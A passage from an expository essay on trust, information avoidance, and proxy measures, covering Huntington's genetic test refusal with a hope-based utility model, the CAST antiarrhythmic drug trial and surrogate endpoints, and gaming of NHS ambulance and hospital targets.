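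Vigilance explains the cookie experiment well, because people were asking why a stranger would make such an offer. It doesn't explain why people slack off beside a lazy partner, since they already believe they know what the partner is doing. Nor does it explain the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Wilkinson-Ryan recounts in *The upside of being a sucker* that most people reject offers below three or four dollars, even though they can see what they are being offered.

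These refusals make more sense as deterrence. If people know you would rather lose money than let them exploit you, they have less to gain from trying. Your anger can then benefit you over many encounters, even if you lose something in each one.

Aimone and Houser found that a victim's likely reaction can deter others from cheating. In most of their experiments, 66% of the partners chose to keep the $28. When the partners knew that investors would never learn what their own partner had done, 85% did. An investor who trusted could then expect $3.91 instead of $6.38, and the share of investors who trusted fell from 92% to 59%, even though they were still protected from learning about a betrayal.

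But the investors couldn't punish anyone, because the game was anonymous and they played it only once. The partners were probably trying to spare the investors' feelings or avoid feeling guilty, not to avoid revenge. The result shows that disliking betrayal can bring better treatment, as the deterrence explanation requires, but it doesn't show that fear of retaliation is the reason.

### Assuming that people are honest

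The communication researcher Timothy Levine has found that people mostly assume others are telling the truth and consider deception only when something prompts them to, which helps explain why swindlers succeed even though people are wary of exploitation. The psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris call this tendency "truth bias". *The psychology of being duped* (Yates, 2023) quotes their view that it is "a feature, not a bug", because most people are honest most of the time. If 95 of every 100 statements are true, a listener who believes them all makes five mistakes, fewer than a listener who catches every lie but also rejects one in ten true statements.

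Levine's finding conflicts with the idea that people carefully check everything they hear. It conflicts less with Sperber's account, in which people can stay vigilant in the background and check more closely when they have a reason to. In Levine's theory, an apparent motive to lie can prompt suspicion. An unexplained $2 may do the same. The remaining disagreement is about how much people check before anything looks wrong, and how well that checking works. A skilled swindler tries not to raise suspicion, so a default to belief leaves people exposed when someone has arranged the evidence well.

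### Distrust that nobody corrects

People who usually believe what they hear can still expect too little of strangers. Dunning and colleagues report that participants in two trust games expected 45% and 59% of partners to return money, but 79% and 90% did.

Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, in *Trust as a personal resource*, trace this pessimism partly to one-sided feedback. People often find out when they have trusted someone who cheats them, but usually don't find out when they have refused to deal with someone who would have treated them fairly. Suppose a player can keep $10, or hand it over and get back either $20 or nothing. If 75% of partners are trustworthy, trusting them pays $15 on average. Someone who turns away 50 of these partners gives up about $250 but has no record of the loss, while the few partners who did cheat are much easier to remember.

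Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants videotapes of 56 people and asked them to decide whether to trust each one with money. Some participants never learned what the people had done, some learned only about those they had trusted, and others learned about everyone. All three groups at first underestimated how many of the people were trustworthy. By the end, only the participants who had learned about everyone had corrected their estimates.

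The middle group's failure is surprising, because some of the people they trusted should have turned out to be honest. Perhaps they credited this to their own skill at picking honest people, and assumed they had been right to distrust the others. Someone who trusts no one is in an even worse position, because they get no new evidence at all.

Wilkinson-Ryan argues that the fear of being a sucker can work against people's own goals. She accepts that scepticism is sensible, but thinks people take it too far, applying it where cooperation matters more to them than the small risk of being cheated. Public policy can go wrong in the same way, for example when checks on welfare claimants cost more than the fraud they prevent.

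"Suckers or Saviors?" reports an experiment in which groups of four played 20 rounds of a game. In each round, players could put money into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally among all four. Contributions in such games usually fall as people see others keeping their money. But the experimenters had placed one player in each group who always contributed, and in these groups the others gave more and cooperation did not collapse. The other three had repeated evidence that somebody would cooperate, even in rounds when they had risked nothing themselves, though an outside observer might have called the player who always contributed a sucker.

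## Why some people refuse a genetic test

Some people turn down evidence on purpose, even when it is accurate, cheap and about their own future, unlike people who distrust strangers, who miss useful evidence unintentionally because they never find out who would have been honest. Refusal of the genetic test for Huntington's disease is a well-documented example, and the strongest human evidence against the idea that everyone wants the truth.

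Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that causes involuntary movements, psychiatric problems and a decline in thinking. Symptoms usually begin in middle age, and death follows about 20 years later. The cause is one faulty gene, which contains too many repeats of a short stretch of DNA. Each child of a person with the faulty gene has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

Since 1993, laboratories have been able to count the repeats in a blood sample. People with 40 or more repeats will develop the disease, while people with 36 to 39 may or may not (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025, *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease*). Only 4.5% of British results from 2010 to 2014 fell in that uncertain range (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016, *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*), so the test nearly always gives a definite answer. But there is no cure, and in November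 2026 the US regulator was still reviewing what could become the first approved treatment to slow the disease (HDBuzz, *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*).

### How few people take the test

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Researchers interviewed and examined them about every nine months. Over ten years, about 7% took the test, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease.

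The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the required consultations. When the researchers asked participants why they hadn't taken the test, 20% said the financial cost was an important reason and 8% said the time it took was. But 60% said an important reason was that they preferred to live with uncertainty. Testing before symptoms was only slightly more common in Canada, where national health care makes the test cheaper and a bad result threatens insurance less.

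The study left out anyone who had taken the test before it began. Baig and colleagues instead counted nearly all British tests, and estimated that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk took one between 1994 and 2014. The same method gives 12% to 15% in Northern Ireland and 15% in the Australian state of Victoria. A Slovenian study reported 45%, but it divided the number of tests by the number of at-risk people doctors already knew about, which makes uptake look higher. Hensman Moss and colleagues put the share who decline at over 75%. So true uptake is probably closer to one in six than one in twenty, but most people at risk still do not take the test.

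Some people go untested because they don't know that a relative had the disease or because they live far from a clinic, not because they are avoiding the answer. British insurers may ask for the result if someone wants more than £500,000 of cover, according to *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 primer for doctors. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) lists common reasons for declining, including worry about the effect on children, fear of a bad result and a decision not to know.

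### Planning as if healthy

Oster and colleagues also found that people who were certain they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those who were certain they did not. They were also more likely to divorce, change what they did for recreation or make a major financial change.

People who hadn't been tested behaved almost exactly like people who were certain they did not have the gene. One might expect their behavior to fall somewhere in between, so that if knowing they had the gene led 20% of people to make some change, a 50% risk would lead about 10% to make it. Even the untested people with the most symptoms mostly acted as if they did not have the gene, although they showed some sign of retiring earlier.

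This could be sensible if retiring too early is much worse than retiring too late. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the general public which mistake they would rather make, and the respondents split evenly. They were not at risk of Huntington's, so their answers are only a rough guide.

Untested people's beliefs about their own risk are less clear. When examiners were at least 99% confident that people had the disease, those people put their chance of having it at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance at all. Oster and colleagues originally concluded that untested people were too optimistic whatever their symptoms. But according to a later correction, people with few symptoms judged their risk about right, and only those with more advanced symptoms were too optimistic.

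### A model in which hope is worth something

Oster and colleagues explain these choices with a model that the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published in 2005. In this model, people care about what will happen to them and also enjoy or dread it beforehand. Without the test, a person can hold whatever belief is best for them overall, but must plan according to it. After the test, they have to believe the result.

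Let p be the chance of having the gene. Life is worth 1 to a healthy person who planned for health, 0 to an ill person who planned for illness, and −Ω to an ill person who planned for health. The weight on hope, δ, is how much looking forward to a life counts compared with living it. The test costs C.

1. Without the test, the person believes they are healthy and looks forward to a life worth 1, which adds δ. The life itself is worth (1 − p) − pΩ on average. (At a 50% risk, this is the best belief to hold if planning wrongly is equally costly for the healthy and the ill.)
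2. With the test, the chance of good news is 1 − p. Looking forward is therefore worth δ(1 − p) on average. The life itself is worth 1 − p, because the person now plans correctly.
3. Subtracting the first total from the second, and then the cost, gives the value of the test:

p(Ω − δ) − C

On average, the test prevents a loss of pΩ from bad planning but causes a loss of pδ in hope. Suppose p is 0.5, Ω is 0.4 and C is 0.05.

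| | Hope | Life itself | Cost of test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, no test | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| δ = 0.6, test | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| δ = 0.1, no test | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| δ = 0.1, test | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The person declines the test when the weight on hope is 0.6 and accepts it when the weight is 0.1. The decision changes at a weight of 0.3. At 0.6, the person would decline even if the test cost nothing.

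Refusing the test doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that knowing the answer does not change how good the outcomes are. That assumption fails here, because someone who learns that they have the gene can still plan as if they were healthy, but can no longer look forward to being healthy. When beliefs affect utility directly, even free evidence can leave a person worse off, just as a summary can spoil a crime novel.

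The model also fits two other findings. If δ is less than Ω, the test becomes more valuable as the risk rises, and people did take it more often as their symptoms grew. Once people accept that they are ill, they have no hope left to protect, and they may want proof for a disability claim. In another study, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to take the test.

### Declining with accurate beliefs

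Caring about hope is not enough to make someone refuse. Suppose the untested person believed the true odds, and hope rose in proportion to the value of the life they expected. Good and bad news would then balance out on average, and better planning would give them more to look forward to. The test would be worth (1 + δ)pΩ − C, which is 0.27 when δ is 0.6. In this version of the model, people refuse only because the test would end a false belief.

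The result changes if hope does not rise in proportion to the chance of being healthy. Suppose even odds feel 80% as good as being sure of health, and being sure of illness feels like 0. The test then lowers average hope from 0.8 to 0.5. If the person puts a weight of 0.6 on hope, the loss is 0.18, which is more than the 0.15 gained from better planning after subtracting the test's price, so the person refuses. With a weight of 0.1, the loss is only 0.03 and the person accepts.

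The economist Botond Kőszegi proposed a similar model in 2003. Oster and colleagues preferred their own, partly because Kőszegi's could not explain why people were too optimistic. After the correction, that objection applies only to people with more advanced symptoms. Their other objection still stands: Kőszegi's model can explain why people plan as if they were healthy, but only if planning wrongly is much worse for the healthy than for the ill.

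In either model, refusing is rational only if people are right about how much hope they would lose by taking the test. They may overestimate the loss. In *Are You at Risk of a Genetic Disease?*, Malcom reports research that people generally have few adverse mental health outcomes after testing. Hensman Moss and colleagues include an account by someone who received a positive result, felt unsupported, and later found that the result motivated them to travel and pursue their goals sooner. However, people who choose the test may be those who cope best with bad news, so we can't assume that others would react the same way.

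### Other people who look away

Investors show a milder form of the same behaviour. *The Ostrich Effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) found that Scandinavian and American investors checked their accounts more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. Investors could learn from the news that the market had fallen, so they may have been avoiding seeing how much they themselves had lost. Some may also have had more reason to trade when prices were rising.

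Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) reviewed many studies of this kind in *Information Avoidance* and concluded that people can have a reason to avoid information even when it is useful and free, and when nobody else will react to their having it. The password to the vault doesn't meet that last condition, because it was dangerous to know only because of what the powerful being would do.

It is hard to prove that people are avoiding information when getting it takes money or effort, because they may just be saving the money or effort. The evidence is better when they give up money to stay ignorant. Oster and colleagues cite a study in Malawi by the economist Rebecca Thornton, in which 20% of participants did not collect their HIV test results even though she offered to pay them to do so.

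Newer work suggests another motive. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu and colleagues combined experiments in which 6,531 participants could easily find out how their decisions would affect someone else. About 40% chose not to. Participants made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could choose whether to find out than when the experimenters told them the consequences. Those who chose not to find out may have been protecting their good opinion of themselves while taking more money.

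### Not looking and deceiving oneself

Someone who refuses the Huntington's test and puts their risk at 50% has less information than they could, but is not deceiving themselves. They know they haven't looked, and they can allow for both possibilities. Self-deception requires interpreting the evidence so that the person would feel healthy whether or not the disease had begun, for example by explaining away every tremor.

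Hensman Moss and colleagues also include an account by a man who learned in his thirties that his grandmother had had the disease. He put off the test until he and his partner wanted a child. He had 40 repeats, and the couple turned to IVF with genetic testing of the embryos. He waited to be tested until the result could change an important decision, which is largely in line with the theory of the value of information.

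The people most likely to be deceiving themselves in Oster and colleagues' study are those who had unmistakable signs of the disease but said they had no chance of having the gene. But the disease can damage parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own impairments, as Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. In studies they review, patients underestimated their own difficulties but judged other people's accurately. In another, half of the people who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. The hope of having escaped the gene cannot explain this, because they already knew they had it.

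Klinowski and Paulsen also note that people with the most visible symptoms were the most likely to report no risk, whereas the model with chosen beliefs implies that the share reporting no risk should never rise with risk. The later correction makes their explanation more plausible, because the only people it still shows to be too optimistic are those whose awareness the disease is most likely to have impaired. They accept that wishful thinking may also play a part, particularly among people who don't have the gene.

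### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

Even if self-deception is comforting, it seems odd that evolution favoured it, since people with false beliefs make worse decisions. In 2011, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar who knows the truth may seem nervous and has to keep two versions of events in mind. Someone who believes the false version has neither problem. If others discover the falsehood, they may also forgive it as an honest mistake, which is useful because people react strongly to being cheated.

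Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), with 688 participants in two experiments. After everyone had done a difficult mental task, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. In private, these participants then overrated their performance more than the others did. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback. Those who got better feedback by chance became more confident and therefore more persuasive. In a later study with Egon Tripodi, they found that competitive debaters came to believe more strongly in whichever side the organisers had randomly assigned them.

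These experiments show that people with a reason to persuade others tend to convince themselves, and that being convinced makes them more persuasive. They don't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose. One reason to doubt that it did is that people are poor at catching liars, so a liar may have little to gain from believing the lie. In experiments, people distinguish lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most such experiments use strangers who have little at stake and cannot ask questions.

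The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that a false belief is self-deception only if the person also holds an accurate one somewhere in their mind. By that standard, the overconfident participants may only have been biased. Pinker accepts that self-deception can be useful for fooling others, but not when its only purpose is to motivate the self-deceiver. An untested person who privately hopes to be healthy often has no one else to fool, so von Hippel and Trivers's theory does not explain that hope well.

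Believing one's own lies also carries a risk that ordinary lying avoids. A car seller who has convinced himself that a faulty car is safe may sell it more easily, but he may also drive his children in it, unaware of the danger.

### Hope as a proxy for health

People who feel sure they are healthy usually are, so the feeling can serve as a proxy for health. Someone who ignores symptoms to keep that feeling is like the controller that lights a candle under its sensor. But unlike the candle, which did nothing for the householder, years of hope are good in themselves. This is why Oster and colleagues do not regard refusing the test as a mistake.

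Refusing the test to protect a feeling of hope doesn't affect whether a person has the Huntington's gene. In the worked example, the only harm comes from bad planning, which makes the life itself worth 0.20 less on average. The harm is greater if a disease is treatable. Suppose an early treatment, available only to people who take the test, would raise the value of an ill person's life from 0 to 0.3. The person with a weight on hope of 0.6 would now accept the test, because it would be worth 0.09 to them. A person with a weight of 0.9 would still refuse, and their life itself would be worth 0.35 less on average than if they had taken the test. With an infectious disease such as HIV, refusing the test may also harm other people.

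According to the 2024 primer, fewer than 20% of people at risk of Huntington's ask for the test, mainly because no treatment slows the disease. A new gene therapy, which surgeons deliver directly into the brain, may show how much of the refusal this explains. HDBuzz reports that the US regulator aims to decide on it by 1 May 2027. If the regulator approves it and doctors offer it early in the disease, the model predicts that more people will want to know their result.

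## Heart drugs that improved the measurement and raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors treating heart attack survivors had plenty of accurate evidence about their patients' heart rhythms. Based on that evidence, they prescribed drugs that killed some of those patients.

After a heart attack, many survivors have extra heartbeats, which they may not feel, that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that frequent extra beats go with a death rate about four times higher. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the beats very effectively. US regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disorders. Doctors also began giving them to heart attack survivors, believing that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths, although earlier trials of rhythm drugs had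 not shown this.

By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs (Maloney 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). The true goal V was survival, and the proxy M was the number of extra heartbeats an hour, which doctors counted with a portable monitor.

### A trial in which the proxy had already improved

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It tested encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine. From June 1987, investigators recruited people with few or no symptoms who had at least six extra beats an hour. All had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The trial then went as follows:

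1. Each patient tried one or more of the drugs, to find one that suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats.
2. Patients left the trial if no drug did this, if their extra beats increased, or if they could not tolerate the drugs.
3. The investigators randomly assigned the others either to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo.
4. They counted deaths from abnormal rhythms, and deaths from any cause.

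By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had begun the first step and 1,727 of them had reached the third. The design favoured the drugs, because the investigators randomised only people whose M had already improved, and anyone who died while trying out a drug never entered the comparison.

The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients, enough to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths over three years. They chose a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for a benefit. Before any results came in, an independent monitoring board added an advisory limit for harm.

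In September 1988 the board saw its first figures, with the groups labelled only Drug X and Drug Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other, which was taking the drugs, had 19 among 571. The board judged these too few to act on and decided not to find out which group was which. Its members had chosen to work this way to stay objective, much as Ann declined to see a coin toss in case she overreacted to it.

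The gap widened over the winter. The board learned which group was which in March 1989, and in April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when only 15% of the expected events had occurred. The investigators published the results that August in *Preliminary report* (1989), and the final figures in 1991. They had followed the patients for an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
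|---|---|---|
| **1989 report: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| **1991 report: patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.4%) | 25 (3.4%) |

DeMets and Friedman's table shows that the final totals of 63 and 26, which writers often report as deaths, include eight people whom doctors resuscitated. Without those eight, there was about one extra death for every 25 patients who took the drugs.

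*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an estimate that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people, which is probably too high. Even if all 200,000 users of the two drugs had faced the trial patients' extra risk, the drugs would have caused about 8,000 extra deaths in ten months. Flecainide had been on sale for less than four years, and many of its users had other conditions.

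Too few deaths had occurred to judge moricizine, so the investigators went on testing it alone. This time they gave some patients a placebo during the first two weeks. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on the placebo. The first trial could not have detected such an early danger because everyone in its opening step took an active drug.

### Why removing the beats did not remove the danger

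CAST is a case of causal failure, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. A simple account of the causes has four parts:

- damaged heart muscle → extra beats
- damaged heart muscle → fatal rhythm → death
- drug → fewer extra beats
- drug → fatal rhythm → death

The extra beats predicted death because damaged heart muscle caused both, not because the beats themselves caused death. The drugs removed the beats without repairing the muscle, and they could provoke a fatal rhythm themselves.

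A low count is a sign of a healthier heart in a patient who takes no drug, but a patient on flecainide may have a low count however bad the damage is. The monitor still counts the beats correctly, but the count is no longer a good indicator of that patient's risk.

How the drugs killed people is less certain. Maloney suggests that they could turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more likely to develop one when its blood supply fell. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply were about as common in both groups, but more often fatal in patients on the drugs. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to the scarring and poor blood supply left by the heart attacks.

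CAST doesn't prove that the extra beats were harmless, because suppressing them might have saved a few patients while the drugs killed more. But Maloney points out that beta blockers, another type of heart drug, improved survival in similar patients, apparently not by suppressing the beats. This suggests that the beats mattered little.

Nobody gamed the measure, unlike with the English ambulance and hospital targets, and doctors and patients both wanted the patients to live. The manufacturers also wanted sales, and Maloney writes that their advertisements played down the risk of rhythm problems. But the drugs would have improved the measure just as much if the advertisements had been honest.

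Demski and Garrabrant argue that the only way to avoid causal failure is to get counterfactuals right, which means working out correctly what would have happened under a different action. More patient records would have shown the same link between extra beats and death, so they would not have helped the doctors. CAST used the placebo group to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without the drugs.

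Doctors may have since overcorrected. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they have applied the result to people with heart conditions the trial did not study.

### When a substitute can be trusted

Medical researchers call a measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about a surrogate endpoint, or substitute endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a substitute is valid if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making* sets out his main criterion, which is that the substitute must capture all of the treatment's effect on the outcome. If Z is the treatment a patient receives, and we ignore the timing of events, this means that

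P(V | M, Z) = P(V | M)

Once you know M, knowing the treatment must not help you predict V any better. M must also predict V, and a treatment that changes M must change the average risk.

The number of extra beats fails this test. If it had captured the drugs' whole effect on the risk of death, two patients with the same count would have had the same risk, whether or not they were taking a drug. Patients on the drugs had lower counts, so fewer of them would have died than patients not taking them, but more did.

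Critics have called the criterion both too strict and too lenient. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because few substitutes account for everything a treatment does. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criterion ignores causes that the substitute and the outcome share. A substitute can therefore pass without causing the outcome, since comparing patients who happen to have the same M is different from setting M by experiment.

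A substitute measure can mislead even when it causes the outcome. Yin and colleagues describe a hypothetical example in which a drug affects survival only by suppressing extra heartbeats.

| | Beats are deadly | Beats are nearly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 30% | 70% |
| Beats suppressed without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Beats suppressed with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survive if beats are not suppressed | 0% | 98% |
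| Survive if beats are suppressed | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed beats from 31% to 93%. Suppression itself improves survival, which would be 99% if everyone's beats were suppressed and 69% if nobody's were. But the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%, because most of the patients who gain suppression hardly needed it, while some who did need it lose it. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

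The paradox is unlikely to explain the deaths in CAST, because the investigators randomised only patients whose beats the drug had suppressed. But it does show that knowing the direction of each effect is not enough to tell whether a treatment helps. Yin and colleagues prove that, if a treatment works only through the substitute, the paradox cannot occur when the substitute has a large enough effect on the outcome. In their example, an effect of more than 37 percentage points on survival would be enough. That threshold is the share of treated patients whose beats continue (7%) plus the share of untreated patients who have suppressed beats and survive (30%). Suppression raises survival by only 30 points, so their result does not rule out the paradox.

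A substitute measurement that worked for one treatment may also fail for the next. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) proposes ways to estimate this risk before a new trial relies on a substitute. The estimates are meant to supplement medical judgement about whether the substitute makes sense.

Blood pressure has been a more reliable substitute measurement than most. High blood pressure is a major cause of strokes and heart attacks, so lowering it acts on a cause of the harm. Many countries approve drugs because they lower it. But Yin and colleagues cite a study that linked one class of these drugs, calcium channel blockers, to a higher risk of heart attacks. The study compared patients who had had heart attacks with others who had not, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it is still a reason to keep checking each new type of drug.

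### How often the bet pays off

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can sell a drug once the drug has improved a substitute measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, but the company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, for which the usual substitute is the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks or disappears.

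Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed up 90 approvals of this kind granted from 2012 to 2020, counting each use of a drug separately. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no such benefit for 30, and the effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, although only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival.

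In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked only at the 102 approvals since 1992 that the FDA had converted to full approval. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 34 of them, or a third. Quality of life also matters to patients, but only 35 of the trials reported on it, and 14 of those found an improvement.

Sometimes the substitute measurement improves while survival gets worse, as in CAST. In 2014 the FDA approved olaparib for a type of ovarian cancer, based on the response rate among 137 patients who all took the drug. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* reports that a later randomised trial with 266 patients found a negative effect on survival, and that the manufacturer withdrew the drug for that use.

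Regulators have come to rely more on substitutes. In *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, Al-Faruque (2026) describes Shkabari and colleagues' study of 385 US cancer drug approvals. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share based mainly on survival fell from 40% to 18.7%, and the share based on the response rate rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most of the recent approvals that relied on substitutes were regular approvals, which do not require a confirmatory trial.

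### The cost of waiting for deaths

Researchers use substitutes because measuring survival takes many patients and a long time. A pilot study of about 500 patients was enough to show that the heart drugs suppressed extra beats, but CAST needed thousands of patients and years of follow-up to measure deaths. It produced a result in less than two years only because the drugs did so much harm.

Accelerated approval brings important drugs to patients about three years earlier, according to Tibau and colleagues. For someone with advanced cancer, that can be too long to wait. Imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached some of them early through accelerated approval. Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs that prolonged survival tended to complete their confirmatory trials sooner. Their median time to regular approval was 2.2 years, compared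 with 3.7 years for the rest.

Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave 178,708 older Americans 76,164 extra years of life, an average of about five months each. Three approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain, so the policy can prolong life overall even if most of the drugs approved under it do not. Each year of life gained cost about $263,000, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value.

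Regulators can reduce the risk by still counting deaths when a trial's main endpoint is something else. Draft guidance from the FDA (2025), not yet final in mid-2026, recommends this for randomised cancer trials, with survival as a measure of safety. Companies would have to plan in advance to check whether a drug was shortening lives, even if they sought approval because it shrank tumours. The guidance would do little for trials in which every patient takes the new drug, because they have no comparison group to show how many would have died without it. Shkabari and colleagues found that such trials supported 12.9% of cancer drug approvals in 2006–2010 and 37.2% in 2021–2025.

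## Ambulance and hospital targets in England

In the early 2000s, managers in England's National Health Service (NHS) could lose their jobs over waiting times that their own organisations recorded. They could therefore benefit from misleading figures, whereas the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs gained nothing from a misleading count of heartbeats.

### Stars and targets

The NHS is funded by taxes and mostly free to use. By 2001, its patients had faced long waits for treatment for decades. That year the government began publishing a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services). Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", a bad rating publicly shamed a trust's managers and could get them dismissed, while a good one gave them more freedom from central control.

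Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target, but a few key targets mattered most. Ambulance crews had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls, known as Category A, within eight minutes. Emergency departments had to deal with a rising share of their patients within four hours. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell in stages from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation.

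The recorded figures improved quickly. The eight-minute target had existed since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts met it for only 40% of Category A calls. By the end of 2002–03, the first year it was a key target for the ratings, the worst trust managed nearly 70%. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how much of this improvement was real.

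### How trusts met the targets

A chart of honestly recorded ambulance response times should show no sudden jump at eight minutes. Some trusts' records had a spike there and a shortage of times just above it, which strongly suggests that somebody had changed times between eight and nine minutes to less than eight. The health service inspectorate found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts.

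The percentages also depended on which calls a trust put in Category A. Some trusts put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category, and others put in more than 50%. Bevan and Hood treat this mainly as a problem of loose definitions, and the variation doesn't prove that anyone reclassified calls to improve a score. But it made trusts hard to compare, and some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that had been put in Category A.

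Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A queuing ambulance can't answer another call, so this could delay help for the next patient. Other hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on finding a bed for emergency patients, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients got through emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Some patients may have misjudged the time, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

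The clearest harm came from a target for eye patients' first appointments. One major hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which the target didn't cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and the true number was probably higher.

Like the rat farming in Hanoi, these are cases of adversarial failure. Changing 8.5 minutes to 7.9 deceives the government directly, because the record then looks the same whether or not the ambulance arrived in time. The eye hospital may not have falsified anything. It did see its new patients sooner, and its figures were misleading only to someone who took them as evidence about eye care in general.

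Targets can also discourage people from doing as well as they could. A manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's result has a reason not to beat this year's target by much. Bevan and Hood quote a description of Soviet factories, where a wise director would fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%.

In the studies Bevan and Hood review, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Nobody knows the true share, because no one audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood expect gaming to spread once honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. They add that a suspicious observer might think the government preferred not to check for gaming, since it wanted good figures too.

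### A higher score with longer waits

There were also strong allegations that some ambulance trusts had moved their depots from the countryside to towns. Moving depots requires no false records, but it can still leave patients worse off. Suppose a trust receives 100 life-threatening calls. Crews reach 70 within 8 minutes, another 10 in 9 minutes, and the remaining 20, in remote villages, in 20 minutes. The trust then moves some crews into town.

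| Calls | Wait before | Wait after | Change in total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Under 8 minutes | Unchanged | 0 |
| 10 | 9 minutes | 7.5 minutes | −15 minutes |
| 20 | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | +100 minutes |

The score rises from 70% to 80%, so the trust now meets the 75% target, but its patients wait 85 minutes longer in total. Cutting a 9-minute wait to 7.5 raises the score, while reaching a village in 20 minutes instead of 25 does not, because both times count as failures.

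If staff had instead falsified the ten 9-minute times, the score would also have risen to 80%, and none of these patients would have waited longer. In this example, meeting the target honestly is worse for patients in the short run, but falsification does harm later by hiding the need for more crews.

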